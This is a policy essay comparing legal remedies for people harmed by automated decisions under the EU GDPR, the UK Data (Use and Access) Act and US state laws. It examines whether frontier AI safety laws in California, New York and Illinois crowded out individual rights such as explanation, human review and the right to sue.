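Companies can avoid Article 22 by having an employee take part in the decision, so courts need a way to tell a real reviewer from someone who only clicks "confirm". The Amsterdam Court of Appeal addressed this in April 2023, in a case about four drivers whose accounts Uber had deactivated after its systems flagged them for suspected fraud. Turki (2026), in *Workplace Data Abuses Could Soon Be Harder to Uncover*, reports that Uber failed to demonstrate meaningful human intervention for three of the four. Uber had not heard the drivers' side, and it had not shown that its reviewers had enough information and authority to change the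 outcome. The law firm BDK Advokati, in *Uber judgment*, considers the ruling valuable because it specifies what genuine involvement includes.

The drivers did not have to prove what happened inside Uber, which held the records. According to Pitane Blue, unions had complained that an earlier Amsterdam judgment put too much of the burden of proof on the workers.

The same court also decided two cases about drivers' access to information. Six Uber drivers wanted to know how the company matched them with passengers, set prices and used ratings. WageIndicator's *April 2023* records that drivers for Ola, an Indian competitor, asked about its "fraud probability score", its earnings profiles and its allocation of rides. The court ordered both companies to disclose specified data and explain certain automated decisions. Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights*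 (2023) reports that the court did not accept trade secrets as a reason to withhold information needed to explain a decision.

Uber did not comply promptly. Eurofound records that in October 2023 a court ordered it to pay €584,000 in penalties to drivers it had dismissed by algorithm, plus €4,000 for each further day of non-compliance. The total equals 146 days at that rate. The campaign group Worker Info Exchange had brought the case, which concerned two drivers, one from Portugal and one from the United Kingdom. The penalties punished Uber for ignoring a court and were not based on what the drivers had lost.

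Drivers had obtained a stronger order two years earlier. UK Human Rights Blog's *Amsterdam Court orders reinstatement of Uber drivers dismissed by algorithm* (2021) describes a judgment that annulled several dismissals under Article 22 and ordered Uber to reinstate the drivers. Uber had not appeared in court, so nobody challenged the drivers' account. The case is therefore weak evidence of what a claimant can win against a company that defends itself.

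### How often claimants win more than information

| Case | Result for the claimants | More than information? |
|---|---|---|
| Uber dismissals, Amsterdam, 2021 | Order to reinstate drivers, in Uber's absence | Yes |
| Uber deactivations, Amsterdam, 2023 | Finding in favour of three of four drivers, then €584,000 in penalties | Yes |
| Uber and Ola data requests, Amsterdam, 2023 | Personal data and explanations | No |
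| SCHUFA, CJEU, 2023 | Ruling that a score can be a decision, with the case returned to Wiesbaden | No |
| Dun & Bradstreet Austria, CJEU, 2025 | Right to a usable explanation | No |

These cases are the best known because they settled points of law, so two out of five can't be taken as a success rate. In 2022 the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank, drew on a wider set of more than 70 court judgments, regulators' decisions and policy documents on automated decisions under the GDPR. But nobody seems to have published a count of how often claimants got a decision reversed or received compensation.

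Even a complete count of judgments could understate or overstate how effective Article 22 is. It would miss applicants whose banks reconsider after one email, which may be the most common way the right works. It would also miss people who never learn that software refused them and people who suspect the bank's explanation is wrong but give up.

Complaining to a regulator is cheaper than going to court. In May 2023 Berlin's data protection authority fined a bank €300,000 after its software rejected an online application for a credit card. The customer, who had a good credit score and a regular high income, asked why. The bank gave only general information about its scoring and would not say what had counted against the customer. The authority found breaches of Article 22 and of the duty to explain. The complaint was almost the same as our loan applicant's. The authority acted on it without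 the customer having to pay a lawyer, but a fine does not get an applicant the credit card.

### Compensation after Brillen Rottler

To claim under Article 82, a person needs a breach of the GDPR, actual damage, and a causal link between them. The CJEU considered all three in a March 2026 case. A man living in Austria had signed up for the newsletter of Brillen Rottler, a German optician, and asked for access to his data thirteen days later. The optician refused because it believed he routinely sent such requests in order to demand compensation when companies mishandled them.

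The CJEU's *Judgment of the Court in Case C-526/24* (2026) states that a company may refuse a request, even a person's first, if it was made solely to claim compensation later for an alleged breach. *Brillen Rottler*, an analysis by the law firm Arthur Cox, stresses that the company must still prove the abusive intention on the facts of each case and cannot refuse requests in bulk.

The other half of the ruling helps honest claimants. Greenberg Traurig's *CJEU First Request for Access May Be Rejected as Abusive Under GDPR* explains that a company can be liable for refusing access even if it did nothing else wrong with the data. People cannot recover for a loss of control they caused by handing over their data to make a claim. A refused borrower's case is different because she gave the bank her data to get a loan. If the bank wrongly ignores her request for an explanation, she can claim for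 that, provided she shows that this actually harmed her.

Recovering the cost of the refused loan is much harder. Suppose she proves that the bank broke Article 22, and that she paid $2,000 extra to borrow elsewhere. The bank can reply that an employee would also have refused her. If its reviewers reverse only one refusal in five, a court may well conclude that the breach made no difference. She would need good evidence of how the software treated her to show that her own case was one of the mistakes. If the bank followed Article 22 and its reviewer made an honest error, she may have no GDPR breach to claim for.

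### "Solely", and the other limits

The word "solely" in Article 22 excludes many decisions. *With reference to the judgment of the Court of Justice*, published by the legal publisher Mondaq, explains that Article 22 does not apply if someone at the bank really considers the application and decides, but that merely pretending to review it doesn't count.

Suppose a bank refuses 200,000 applications a year. If employees spend fifteen minutes reviewing each one, the bank needs 50,000 hours of work, or about 30 full-time staff. If they spend thirty seconds, one person can do it all. Article 22 doesn't apply to decisions reviewed for fifteen minutes but probably applies to those reviewed for thirty seconds. Applicants get the same letter with an employee's name at the bottom in both cases, so they would have to suspect that the review was cursory before they could ask about it. Even the slower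 reviewers might change few results, since the hearing officers Citron described assumed that the computer was right.

The AI Act's right to an explanation, in Article 86, covers more decisions than GDPR Article 22 because it also applies when a person takes part in the decision, and one court has already asked what it means. A Bulgarian telecoms company, Yettel, sued a customer over unpaid bills, and the customer argued that the automatic calculation of the charges fell under Article 86. Inside Global Tech's *CJEU Receives Questions on the AI Act Relating to Automated Decision-Making* (2025) reports that the Sofia court sent 17 questions to the CJEU in November 2024. The first question, published in the CJEU's *‘YETTEL BULGARIA’ EAD v FB* (2025), is whether consumers may know which elements and parameters went into their automated invoices.

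Two years later, the CJEU does not appear to have ruled. When it does, it may say little about Article 86 of the AI Act, because that article did not apply when the Sofia court referred the case and billing phone calls is not on the Act's list of high-risk uses.

A two-year wait is not unusual. The EU Court of Justice took about that long to decide SCHUFA's case, and it received the Austrian court's questions about CK in 2022 and answered them in February 2025. By then, a loan to buy a particular house is of little use. Lawyers' fees can also exceed the sum in dispute, and a claimant who requests her own data won't learn how the software treated similar people.

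None of these problems comes from laws on catastrophic AI risk. The word "solely" was already in the EU's 1995 Data Protection Directive, whose Article 15 was the model for Article 22. Slow courts, small claims and secretive defendants were problems before that directive.

The AI Act created the systemic-risk class, but it also created a right to an explanation and left the word "solely" out of it. That was an attempt, though a weak one, to fill this gap. It weakens the possible criticism that legislators had a chance to fix Article 22 after 2023 and spent their effort on powerful models.

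### The proposal to rewrite Article 22

In November 2025, alongside its amendments to the AI Act, the European Commission proposed changes to the GDPR in a package called the Digital Omnibus. The GDPR changes would affect these cases in two ways.

The first change concerns the contract exception. Someone challenging an automated decision can now argue that it was not "necessary" for the contract because an employee could have decided equally well. Under the Commission's text, that argument alone would no longer succeed. The text would also rephrase Article 22 to list when companies may use automated decisions, instead of beginning with a person's right not to be subject to them.

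The Commission's second proposed change would let companies refuse an access request if the person was abusing the right for purposes other than data protection. Turki gives the example of a worker who collects evidence for an employment dispute. Such a rule could seriously damage the remedy, since a loan applicant who suspects discrimination wants her file so that she can challenge the loan decision.

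Researchers at the European Trade Union Institute applied the amendments to four workplace cases that had led to enforcement or a successful claim, including Uber's and Ola's. They concluded that Uber would have been in a stronger position, because it could have called automated fraud detection necessary for its contracts with drivers. The institute works for trade unions, which oppose the changes, but its reading of this point is plausible. The proposal keeps the right to human intervention, so Uber would still have owed the drivers a proper review. However, they might have lost the finding that Uber could not dismiss them by software.

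National governments, negotiating through the Council, have since pulled back from part of this. *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), by the digital rights network EDRi, welcomed the apparent removal of the new Article 22 structure from an early compromise. In April, the Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026) described a text that "preserves the structure of the prohibition with limited exemptions". But the accompanying recital still clarifies that an automated decision can be necessary for a contract even if a person could have made it.

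A draft that the Council of the EU circulated in May replaces the test of purpose with a test of "abusive intention", which the company must demonstrate. The new test is close to the Brillen Rottler ruling and much safer for claimants. However, one of the draft's examples of abuse is a request made with the intention "to adversely affect a judicial procedure". Asking for evidence to support an honest claim should not count as abuse, but a company that is about to be sued has a strong incentive to argue that it does.

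The governments agreed their negotiating position on 21 October 2026. Rudl (2026), in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, reports that Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against it and that the European Parliament expects to settle its position in February. MEPs have tabled more than 1,000 amendments, according to *Data Privacy Ranking* by the campaign site GDPR-OMNIBUS. The present Article 22 remains in force until the institutions agree.

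The official reasons are economic. The Commission estimates that the package could save up to €5 billion in administrative costs by 2029, and Agence Europe's *Cyprus Presidency of EU Council presents revised proposal on simplification of GDPR* quotes its appeal to "the urgency of restoring Europe’s competitiveness". White's *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* reports that Ireland's Europe minister, Thomas Byrne, whose government chaired the final negotiations in the Council, promised lower compliance costs and more innovation.

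The rest of the package also relaxes the rules on cookies and on reporting data breaches, and it makes it easier to train AI systems on personal data. Legislators are therefore unlikely to be weakening Article 22 out of fear of powerful AI, since the same package would make such systems easier to build.

### Britain's relaxation

Britain kept the GDPR in its own law after leaving the EU, and has now gone further than the Council proposes. On 5 February 2026, section 80 of the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 with Articles 22A to 22D. The law firm Hogan Lovells counts this among the most important departures from the EU's version since Brexit in *AI and Automated Decision-Making in the UK (Part I)*.

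Erskine-Fox, in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*, describes a move from a general ban with narrow exceptions to a more permissive system that relies on safeguards. A British lender no longer needs a contract, a law or explicit consent to refuse an applicant using software alone, and can usually rely on its legitimate interests. Stricter rules still apply to decisions that use sensitive data, such as health or ethnic origin. The change does not apply to decisions made before it took effect.

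Under the safeguards in Article 22C, the lender must tell applicants about the decision, let them make representations, and give them a way to obtain human intervention and contest the result. An applicant who wants a refused loan reconsidered has much the same rights as before, and the duty to inform her may make it easier to start a claim. She mainly loses the legal argument that the lender had no right to let software decide. In the Amsterdam cases, that argument went furthest towards a remedy beyond information.

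Since 19 June 2026, the same Act has required organisations to have a procedure for data protection complaints. This could help people who don't know where to turn, depending on how organisations run it. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the British regulator, opened a consultation on new guidance for automated decisions in March, and the law firm Slaughter and May's *New ICO guidance on ADM* found the draft "relatively dense". Courts have had little time to decide what the new articles require.

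Britain's reasons were also economic. When the government introduced the bill in October 2024, it estimated that the whole package would add £10 billion to the economy over ten years. The ICO's *Statement on the commencement of the Data (Use and Access) Act (DUAA)* (2026) told businesses they could use the reforms to "grow and innovate" while still protecting personal information. Britain has no frontier safety law, so its legislators cannot have traded the old Article 22 for one.

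## Frontier safety laws and automated-decision laws in US states

US states are more useful than Britain for studying how a frontier safety law affects rules on automated decisions, because Britain relaxed its rules without having such a law. California, New York and Illinois have frontier safety laws, and these and other states have also passed, rewritten or rejected laws on software that makes decisions about people.

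### Who can enforce the three frontier laws

SB 53, New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, and Illinois's SB 315 require large developers to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risk, report on their new models, and tell the state about serious safety incidents.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed | September 2025 | December 2025, amended in 2026 | July 2026 |
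| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027 |
| Training compute | More than 10^26 operations | The same, at a cost above $100 million | More than 10^26 operations |
| Revenue for the heaviest duties | More than $500 million | More than $500 million | More than $500 million |
| Notable extra duties | Whistleblower protection | Incident reports within 72 hours; payments towards the cost of oversight | Yearly independent audit, from 2028 |
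| Maximum penalty | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Enforcer | Attorney general | Attorney general | Attorney general |
| Can an injured person sue under it? | No | No | No |

Latham & Watkins notes that only the attorney general can enforce the Illinois law, and Morrison Foerster's *New York Enacts the RAISE Act Regulating Frontier AI Models* finds no private right of action in New York's. Under California's SB 53, an employee can sue a developer that punishes them for reporting a danger and can recover lawyers' fees, as Latham & Watkins explains in its guide to the law. But an injured member of the public would have to rely on some other law, such as negligence.

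She could at least report the incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services, because SB 53 would let the public, as well as companies, report safety incidents there (Governor of California, 2025). But the office doesn't have to rule on her case, and she may never see what the developer told it, because the bill exempts developers' incident reports from the state's public records law, according to the California Legislature's summary. In a negligence case, a court might still order the developer to disclose the same facts.

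New York's law became weaker before it reached its final form. Legislators dropped outside audits and whistleblower protections that were in earlier drafts, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations*. The 2026 amendment then cut the maximum penalties, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. A first violation can now cost a developer $1 million instead of $10 million, and each later one $3 million instead of $30 million. For a developer with $500 million in annual revenue, the maximum first penalty is now 0.2 percent of that revenue, and the EU's maximum would be about fifteen times higher.

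New York's 90 percent cut to the RAISE Act's penalties looks more like a concession to industry than the choice of a legislature preoccupied with catastrophe. Industry pressure could also explain why individuals can't sue. New York may tighten the rules again, since Pozza, Scott and White (2026) point out in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* that a new state office can add to them by regulation.

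Illinois's frontier safety law, SB 315, comes closest to displacing individual redress. When Governor JB Pritzker signed it, he warned against letting a few companies "push the costs and detriment onto ordinary people", Capitol News Illinois reported. Yet the law also stops Illinois cities from regulating AI, according to Davis Wright Tremaine. California's SB 53 overrides only local rules about catastrophic risk from frontier developers. If courts read the Illinois clause as broadly as the law firm's summary suggests, Chicago could not give job applicants a right to appeal decisions made by hiring software. That loss is hypothetical until a city tries to pass such an ordinance, but critics can fairly count it against the law.

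### Models below the threshold

Sam McCandlish disclosed that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 used fewer than 10^26 operations, which raises the question of what these laws still cover. Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) explains that SB 53 counts the original training run plus any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material change. A developer therefore can't stay below the 10^26 threshold by splitting training into stages, though it can legitimately do so by using better algorithms.

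Anthropic probably remains covered by SB 53, which applies to a company that has trained any model using more than 10^26 operations and has enough revenue. The company must still publish and follow a safety plan. But SB 53 requires reports on individual models only for those above the 10^26 threshold, so Anthropic could legally release a very capable model below it without a report. The law directs California's technology department to recommend updates every year, so the legislature has a regular occasion to lower the threshold.

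Lowering the training-compute threshold to 10^25 operations, as Anthropic recommends, would cover additional powerful models but still miss a bank's scoring tool. Automated-decision laws can cover such a tool because they apply based on how software affects people. A tool that fits on a laptop can fall under Colorado's new law if it affects who gets a loan.

### Colorado drops the risk rules

Colorado's legislature passed SB 24-205 in May 2024. Holland & Knight (2026) calls it the first American law to put broad duties on the developers and users of high-risk AI systems. It combined risk regulation with rights for individuals, but only the attorney general could enforce either. The legislature postponed its start from February to 30 June 2026, then voted before that date to replace it with SB 26-189.

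| | 2024 act | 2026 act |
|---|---|---|
| Duty of care to prevent discrimination | Yes | No |
| Risk-management programme and yearly impact assessment | Yes | No |
| Duty to report discrimination to the attorney general | Yes | No |
| Notice that software is involved | Yes | Yes |
| Explanation of a refusal | The principal reasons | The decision and the software's role in it |
| Correction of wrong personal data | Yes | Yes |
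| Human review on appeal | Where technically feasible | Where commercially reasonable |
| Private right of action | No | No |

Kaminski worried that legislators would adopt impact assessments and never get round to individual rights. Colorado did nearly the reverse when it abolished the impact assessments and kept the rights. Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) even describes the notice rights as enhanced. That is too generous to the explanation right, since a refused borrower would rather know the bank's reasons than the software's role, but the loss of the risk rules is far larger than any loss in the explanation.

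Catastrophic risk had little to do with Colorado's replacement of its AI Act, as the state has no frontier safety law. Taft's *Colorado Act Legislation* traces the new act to years of negotiation between consumer advocates and businesses worried about cost, some of which warned that technology companies would avoid the state. ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework* also mentions criticism that the old act's duties would hold back innovation. According to the Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026), the replacement passed the Senate by 34 votes to 1 and the House by 57 to 6, and the governor signed it on 14 May, less than two weeks after its introduction.

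The legislators also faced a legal challenge to the 2024 act. x.AI, which develops the Grok models, sued in federal court in April 2026, arguing among other things that the act violated freedom of speech. The US Justice Department joined the case on x.AI's side. *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law* (Scace, 2026) reports that the court temporarily blocked enforcement on 27 April. Lowenstein Sandler adds that the attorney general, Phil Weiser, promised not to enforce the old act over the summer, and that a presidential executive order against state AI laws had added to the uncertainty.

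No court appears to have decided whether the 2024 act was constitutional. Because the legislature has repealed the duties that x.AI attacked, the case will probably end without a decision unless the company redirects its challenge to the new act. The repeal takes effect only on 1 January 2027, so the old duties seem to have been formally in force but unenforced since 30 June.

### A refused borrower in Colorado

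Suppose one of the 10,000 wrongly refused applicants applies to a Colorado lender in 2027. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* covers the scoring tool if its output is more than a trivial factor and affects the outcome. This is much wider than the GDPR's rule, which applies only to decisions based "solely" on automated processing. Having an employee review each file, even carefully, doesn't exempt the lender if the score influenced the decision.

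The lender must tell her that it uses the tool, but a prominent link near the application form is enough. If it refuses her, it has thirty days to describe the decision and the tool's role in it. The federal Equal Credit Opportunity Act already entitles her to the main reasons for a credit refusal, and the lender can combine the two notices. She can then ask for the tool's name, its developer, and the types and sources of data it used about her. The lender may withhold trade secrets but must tell her if it does.

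She can have factual errors corrected, such as a wrong date of employment, but not scores or predictions. She can also ask for human review. The reviewer must be trained, look at the available primary evidence, have the authority to reverse the refusal, and "not default to the system output". The hearing officers Citron described, who assumed that the computer was right, would not meet these requirements.

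The lender owes her this review only "to the extent commercially reasonable", which weakens the right. If a review costs $150, a lender might argue that it isn't reasonable for a $1,000 loan. The attorney general has to adopt rules on this by 1 January 2027, and much of the right's practical value will depend on them.

If the lender ignores her request, she can complain only to the attorney general, who can seek up to $20,000 per violation, according to ArentFox Schiff. Until 2030, he must usually first give the lender sixty days to fix the violation, unless it broke the law knowingly or repeatedly. That might suit her if it led the lender to review her loan. But the act gives his department $46,190 for its first budget year, on the assumption that it needs another 0.4 of a full-time employee, or about 800 hours a year. If all 10,000 applicants complained and each complaint took an hour,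 the extra employee would need more than twelve years to handle them.

The borrower can still sue under other laws, because the 2026 act leaves existing remedies in place. The act also makes it somewhat easier to bring discrimination claims against the right company. A court must divide fault between the lender and the tool's developer, and neither can use a contract to make the other pay for its own discrimination. These rules don't help a borrower whom the tool refused because of an error that didn't involve discrimination.

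Drivers whom Uber's systems flagged for suspected fraud won their claim to human review in Amsterdam. They would probably have had no such claim in Colorado, because the state's act excludes technology used to prevent fraud.

### A signature and a veto in California

California Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53, a frontier AI safety law, on 29 September 2025. On 13 October, he vetoed SB 7, a bill to protect workers from automated decisions. A critic could readily cite this sequence as evidence that a catastrophic-risk framing crowds out individual redress.

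The final text of SB 7, in LegiScan's *Senate Bill No. 7* (2025), would have required employers to tell workers about automated systems at least thirty days before using them for decisions on matters such as pay, schedules and promotion, and to tell job applicants when software helped with hiring. Employers could not have relied solely on software to discipline or dismiss anyone, and a dismissed worker could have asked for up to twelve months of the data behind the decision. The bill covered independent contractors as well as employees. It did not let workers sue, so fear of private lawsuits can't explain the veto.

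Newsom gave other reasons. HR Dive reports that he agreed unregulated systems could sometimes harm workers but objected to "unfocused notification requirements" that would apply to "even the most innocuous tools". National Law Review quotes his complaint about "overly broad restrictions". He also wanted to see how the state privacy agency's new rules worked before adding more. Fisher Phillips, a law firm that represents employers, says industry groups had estimated the bill would cost more than $1 billion.

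These may not have been Newsom's real reasons for the veto, but he signed a later bill that left out the parts he had criticised. Senator Jerry McNerney, who wrote SB 7, followed it in 2026 with SB 947, which Newsom signed on 30 September 2026. A California State Assembly committee described SB 947 as a narrower version of the vetoed bill. It dropped the general notices and the provisions on hiring, pay and schedules.

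This supports his stated reasons. It also makes crowding out less likely, because when he signed SB 947, SB 53 was still law and attention to catastrophe had grown since the veto. Still, Newsom had political reasons to favor workers that autumn. ABC News' *California Gov. Gavin Newsom signs laws to protect workers from AI risks* (2026) notes that it was his last day to act on bills before leaving office in January, and that he was considering a run for president. At an event with reporters that day, he attacked President Trump for failing to pass comprehensive federal rules, and in a statement he said AI should not "come at the expense of workers and families".

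### How workers lost the right to sue

Crowell & Moring describes an early version of SB 947 that the labor commissioner, public prosecutors and workers could all enforce. The marked-up texts in CalMatters' *SB 947* (2026) show that legislators deleted the workers' right to sue for damages. In later amendments, they replaced "worker" with "employee" and gave dismissed employees a description of their data instead of a copy. Sen. Jerry McNerney's *Legislature Approves No Robo Bosses Act of 2026* (2026) confirms that the version sent to Newsom had no private right of action. The Chamber of Commerce still opposed the bill.

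The remaining law applies from July 2027. An employer that relies mainly on software to dismiss someone must have a person check the result against other evidence, such as a supervisor's evaluation. If that person can't corroborate the result, the employer can't use it. The employee must receive a written notice naming someone to contact, but has no right to a second decision.

The rule on evidence is much better. Once the labor commissioner or a prosecutor shows that an employer used software to discipline someone, the employer has to prove that it did not rely primarily on the software or that it followed the law. The employer bears this burden because it has the records, and the Amsterdam court treated Uber similarly for the same reason.

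The penalty is only $500 per violation. If a proper check costs an employer $150 and the state catches one breach in ten, the expected penalty is $50, so an employer who cared only about money would skip the check. Courts can add punitive damages and lawyers' fees, which would change the calculation in a serious case. But only the state can bring that case. A right to sue would have let dismissed employees raise the odds that a breach is penalized.

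The amendments to SB 947 mostly narrowed employers' duties, and they also exempted some defence and aircraft work. Deleting the right to sue would be strong evidence of crowding out if legislators had added duties about catastrophe in exchange, but the bill contains no such duties.

California's legislators still accepted private lawsuits in other AI bills. On the day he signed SB 947, Newsom also signed AB 1883, which restricts AI surveillance that infers workers' emotions or collects data from their nervous systems, according to Xinhua's *California governor signs laws to protect workers from AI risks* (2026). The bill that passed the Senate let employees sue, according to California Farm Bureau's *Legislature Passes Workplace Technology Restraints, Tech Displacement Notice Bills* (2026). A year earlier, Newsom had signed a law on companion chatbots that EPIC, a privacy campaign group,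 lists as containing a private right of action. The same governor and much the same legislature accepted lawsuits about surveillance and chatbots but not about automated dismissal. Bargaining over each bill probably explains that difference, since a general preoccupation with catastrophe can't.

### The privacy agency's rules

The rules that Newsom cited in his veto come from the California Privacy Protection Agency, which enforces the state's consumer privacy law. They took effect in January 2026, and businesses have until January 2027 to comply with the part on automated decisions. That part covers decisions about lending, housing, education, employment and health care in which software replaces or substantially replaces human judgment.

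Fisher Phillips sums up the rights as notice, access and a chance to opt out. A person can learn how the software used her data, and can usually require the business to decide without the software. The business can refuse the opt-out if it offers an appeal to a human reviewer who can overturn the decision. The appeal is more useful than the opt-out to someone who learns about the software only after being turned down.

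When Newsom vetoed SB 7, Californians were already due to get some of the rights in it, and those rights would apply beyond employment. This weakens the impression that the state had chosen frontier safety over protecting individuals. The agency also requires businesses to assess privacy risks, so California was adding risk regulation and individual rights in the same set of rules.

The rejected loan applicant may not benefit much, however. California's privacy law exempts personal data that federal financial privacy law already covers, and this probably includes most of a bank's loan file. People also can't sue over violations of the automated-decision rules, because the statute allows private lawsuits only over certain data breaches. A worker who suspects discrimination is better placed because she can sue under California's civil rights law. Regulations in force since October 2025 apply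 that law to automated hiring and dismissal.

### The states compared

Connecticut and Illinois have also legislated on automated decisions about jobs. Connecticut's SB 5, adopted in 2026, mainly requires notice and leaves enforcement to the attorney general. Illinois's HB 3773, which the governor signed in August 2024, amended the state's Human Rights Act so that an employer commits a civil rights violation if its use of AI has a discriminatory effect or if it fails to tell workers about that use. Under the Illinois law, a job applicant can complain to the state's human rights department and then go to court, where she can recover back pay or other compensation.

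| State | Frontier safety law | Automated-decision law | Can individuals sue under the decision law? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | SB 53 (2025) | Privacy agency rules (2025); SB 947 (2026) | No |
| Colorado | None | SB 24-205 (2024), replaced by SB 26-189 (2026) | No |
| Connecticut | None | SB 5 (2026), on employment | No |
| Illinois | SB 315 (2026) | HB 3773 (2024), on employment | Yes |
| Minnesota | None | Consumer Data Privacy Act (2024) | No |
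| New York | RAISE Act (2025) | None for private companies in general; New York City regulates hiring tools | No statewide law to sue under |

Minnesota is in the table because its privacy law gives people an unusually direct right to question an automated decision. They can ask why the decision was made and, where feasible, what they could have done to get a different result. If the data was wrong, they can have it corrected and the decision re-evaluated.

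No state in the table gives a loan applicant full redress. Colorado offers her a human review but no way to sue if the lender refuses it. Illinois lets people sue, but only over employment, and its HB 3773 gives them no right to have someone reconsider an honest mistake.

Frontier safety laws are not associated with fewer decision rights in these states. Two of the three states with a frontier law also have a statewide automated-decision law, and one of those two is the only state in the table whose decision law lets individuals sue. The fair comparison is with all 47 states that lack a frontier law, not just Colorado, Connecticut and Minnesota, which are in the table because they have decision laws. To match the rate of two in three, about 31 of the 47 would need comparable decision laws, and far fewer have them.

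Bills on automated decisions also fail in states without a frontier law. Virginia's governor, Glenn Youngkin, vetoed a bill on high-risk AI in March 2025, arguing that it would burden business and deter investment. In Connecticut, broad AI bills passed the Senate in 2024 and 2025 but failed after Governor Ned Lamont objected to their effect on innovation. Both governors' objections closely resemble Newsom's. Neither state had a frontier law that could have drawn legislators' attention away from these bills.

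### Why a few states cannot settle it

This doesn't prove that frontier laws are harmless to individual rights, because only three states in the table have them. If frontier laws had no effect and exactly three of the six states had decision rights by chance, there would still be a 1 in 20 chance that those were the three without frontier laws, which would look like perfect evidence of crowding out. With so few cases, one governor's decision can reverse the pattern. For example, California would look considerably worse if Newsom had vetoed SB 947 too.

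The three states' frontier laws aren't independent cases either. Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* notes that Newsom presented the law as a blueprint for other states, and New York and Illinois then copied much of it. If all three laws leave out a private right of action, this may reflect one drafting decision in California that the other two states copied.

All three states also had Democratic legislatures and governors when they passed their frontier laws, and legislators who are willing to regulate AI developers are probably also willing to regulate employers. This shared willingness could hide crowding out. The table would look the same even if Illinois would have passed a stronger decision law without SB 315.

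HB 3773 came almost two years before SB 315, so the frontier law can't have weakened it, but it also isn't evidence that remedies survive once a frontier law has passed. Only California has passed a major decision law after its frontier law, and the right to sue was removed from that decision law before it passed. New York will be a more informative case over the next few years because it has a frontier law but has yet to make most of its choices about automated decisions.

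A better study would follow individual bills across many states and years. Researchers could compare what happened to automated-decision bills in states where a frontier law narrowly passed with what happened in states where one narrowly failed, since these legislatures should otherwise be fairly similar. They would also need to record amendments, because if they looked only at whether a bill became law, they would count SB 947 as a plain success for workers.

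## Trading safety rules for immunity or federal preemption

Legislators can also take away remedies deliberately, to get AI companies to accept safety rules they would otherwise resist. In 2026 an Illinois bill offered developers immunity from some lawsuits if they published safety documents. Members of Congress have proposed national safety rules that would also stop states from enforcing some of their own AI laws. If either kind of deal covered claims about loans or jobs, it would be the most direct way for a safety law to remove individual redress.

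### Immunity for publishing a safety plan

Senator Bill Cunningham introduced Illinois's SB 3444, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act*, in February 2026. Under the bill, a developer would not be liable for "critical harms" that it had not caused intentionally or recklessly, provided it published and followed a safety protocol and published a report on each new frontier model. The bill defined a critical harm as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in property damage. The harm had to come from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or from a model that acted without meaningful human intervention and did something that would be a crime if a person did it.

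The conditions were easy to meet. The protocol needed only a high-level summary of the developer's tests and precautions, with trade secrets redacted if the developer chose. The developer could skip both documents if it foresaw no material difference in capabilities or risks between the new model and one it had already evaluated. The bill did not require anyone outside the company to check whether the protocol was adequate.

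Victims can normally sue a company for carelessness, but SB 3444 would have required them to prove recklessness or intent. Anat Lior, who studies AI liability at Drexel University, said intent would be very hard to prove (Munis, 2026, *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic’s latest battleground*). Gabriel Weil, who has proposed punitive damages for near-disasters, called the bill's approach "pretty indefensible".

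Suppose the developer worth $50 billion, whose new model has a 2 percent chance of causing $500 billion of harm, could halve that chance with a precaution that costs $300 million. Without the bill's immunity, the precaution would save the owners an expected $500 million in damages, so they would have a financial reason to pay for it. With immunity, it would save them nothing in damages unless a court would consider skipping it reckless. If the disaster happened, the victims would get nothing from the developer, when they could otherwise have shared $50 billion.

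Under the threshold, if a model helped someone kill 99 people with a nerve agent, the families could have sued the developer for negligence, but a hundredth death could have ended all their claims.

The 10,000 wrongly refused loan applicants would have kept their legal claims under SB 3444. Their combined loss of $20 million is far below the threshold, and a loan refusal involves no weapon and, in most cases, nothing resembling a crime. The bill clearly traded safety duties for immunity, but the people who would have lost claims were the victims of catastrophes.

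### OpenAI changes its position

*Illinois Senate subcommittee holds hearing on legislation to regulate AI* (Cutinello, 2026) describes SB 3444 as an OpenAI initiative. Caitlin Niedermeyer of OpenAI testified for the bill in April, and a spokesperson said it focused on reducing serious risks while keeping the technology available (PPC Land, 2026). Anthropic opposed SB 3444 as a "get-out-of-jail-free card against all liability" and supported SB 3261, which would have required developers to publish plans for public safety and child protection. Munis reports that SB 3261 would also have made developers liable if a model caused a child's death, injury or severe emotional distress.

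OpenAI retreated from the bill's liability safe harbor in May. Transformer's *Is OpenAI changing its tune on AI laws?* quotes Niedermeyer's written testimony that "we do not support the liability safe harbor included in SB 3444". She said some people had mistaken OpenAI's silence on that provision for an endorsement. Her explanation is hard to accept, since the safe harbor was the bill's central provision and OpenAI had testified in favour of the bill.

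OpenAI and Anthropic then both supported SB 315, the frontier safety law that Illinois adopted in July. SB 3444 went back to the Senate's Assignments Committee on 22 May (Illinois General Assembly, *SB3444*, 2026) and had not moved by mid-July. Cunningham had already said that the final version was "highly unlikely" to include sweeping relief from liability. A safety group's poll had found 90 percent of Illinois residents against exempting AI companies from liability, although the wording of such a question can strongly affect the answer.

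Illinois therefore got a stricter safety law without granting immunity in exchange, which is evidence against the bargaining claim. But the bill's history partly supports the critics. Transformer reports that SB 315 began as SB 3261, and if Munis describes that earlier bill correctly, it included a legal claim for harmed children that was dropped before the final version. Injured people can't sue under the final law. Legislators may have meant to deal with children elsewhere, since the same committee was considering several chatbot bills, including one that would have made companies liable for dangerous advice.

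### Safe harbors for ordinary harm

Under California's SB 813, which Senator Jerry McNerney introduced in 2025, private organisations approved by the state's attorney general would have certified AI models. In an early version, a developer could have used the certificate as a defence in lawsuits over personal injury or property damage.

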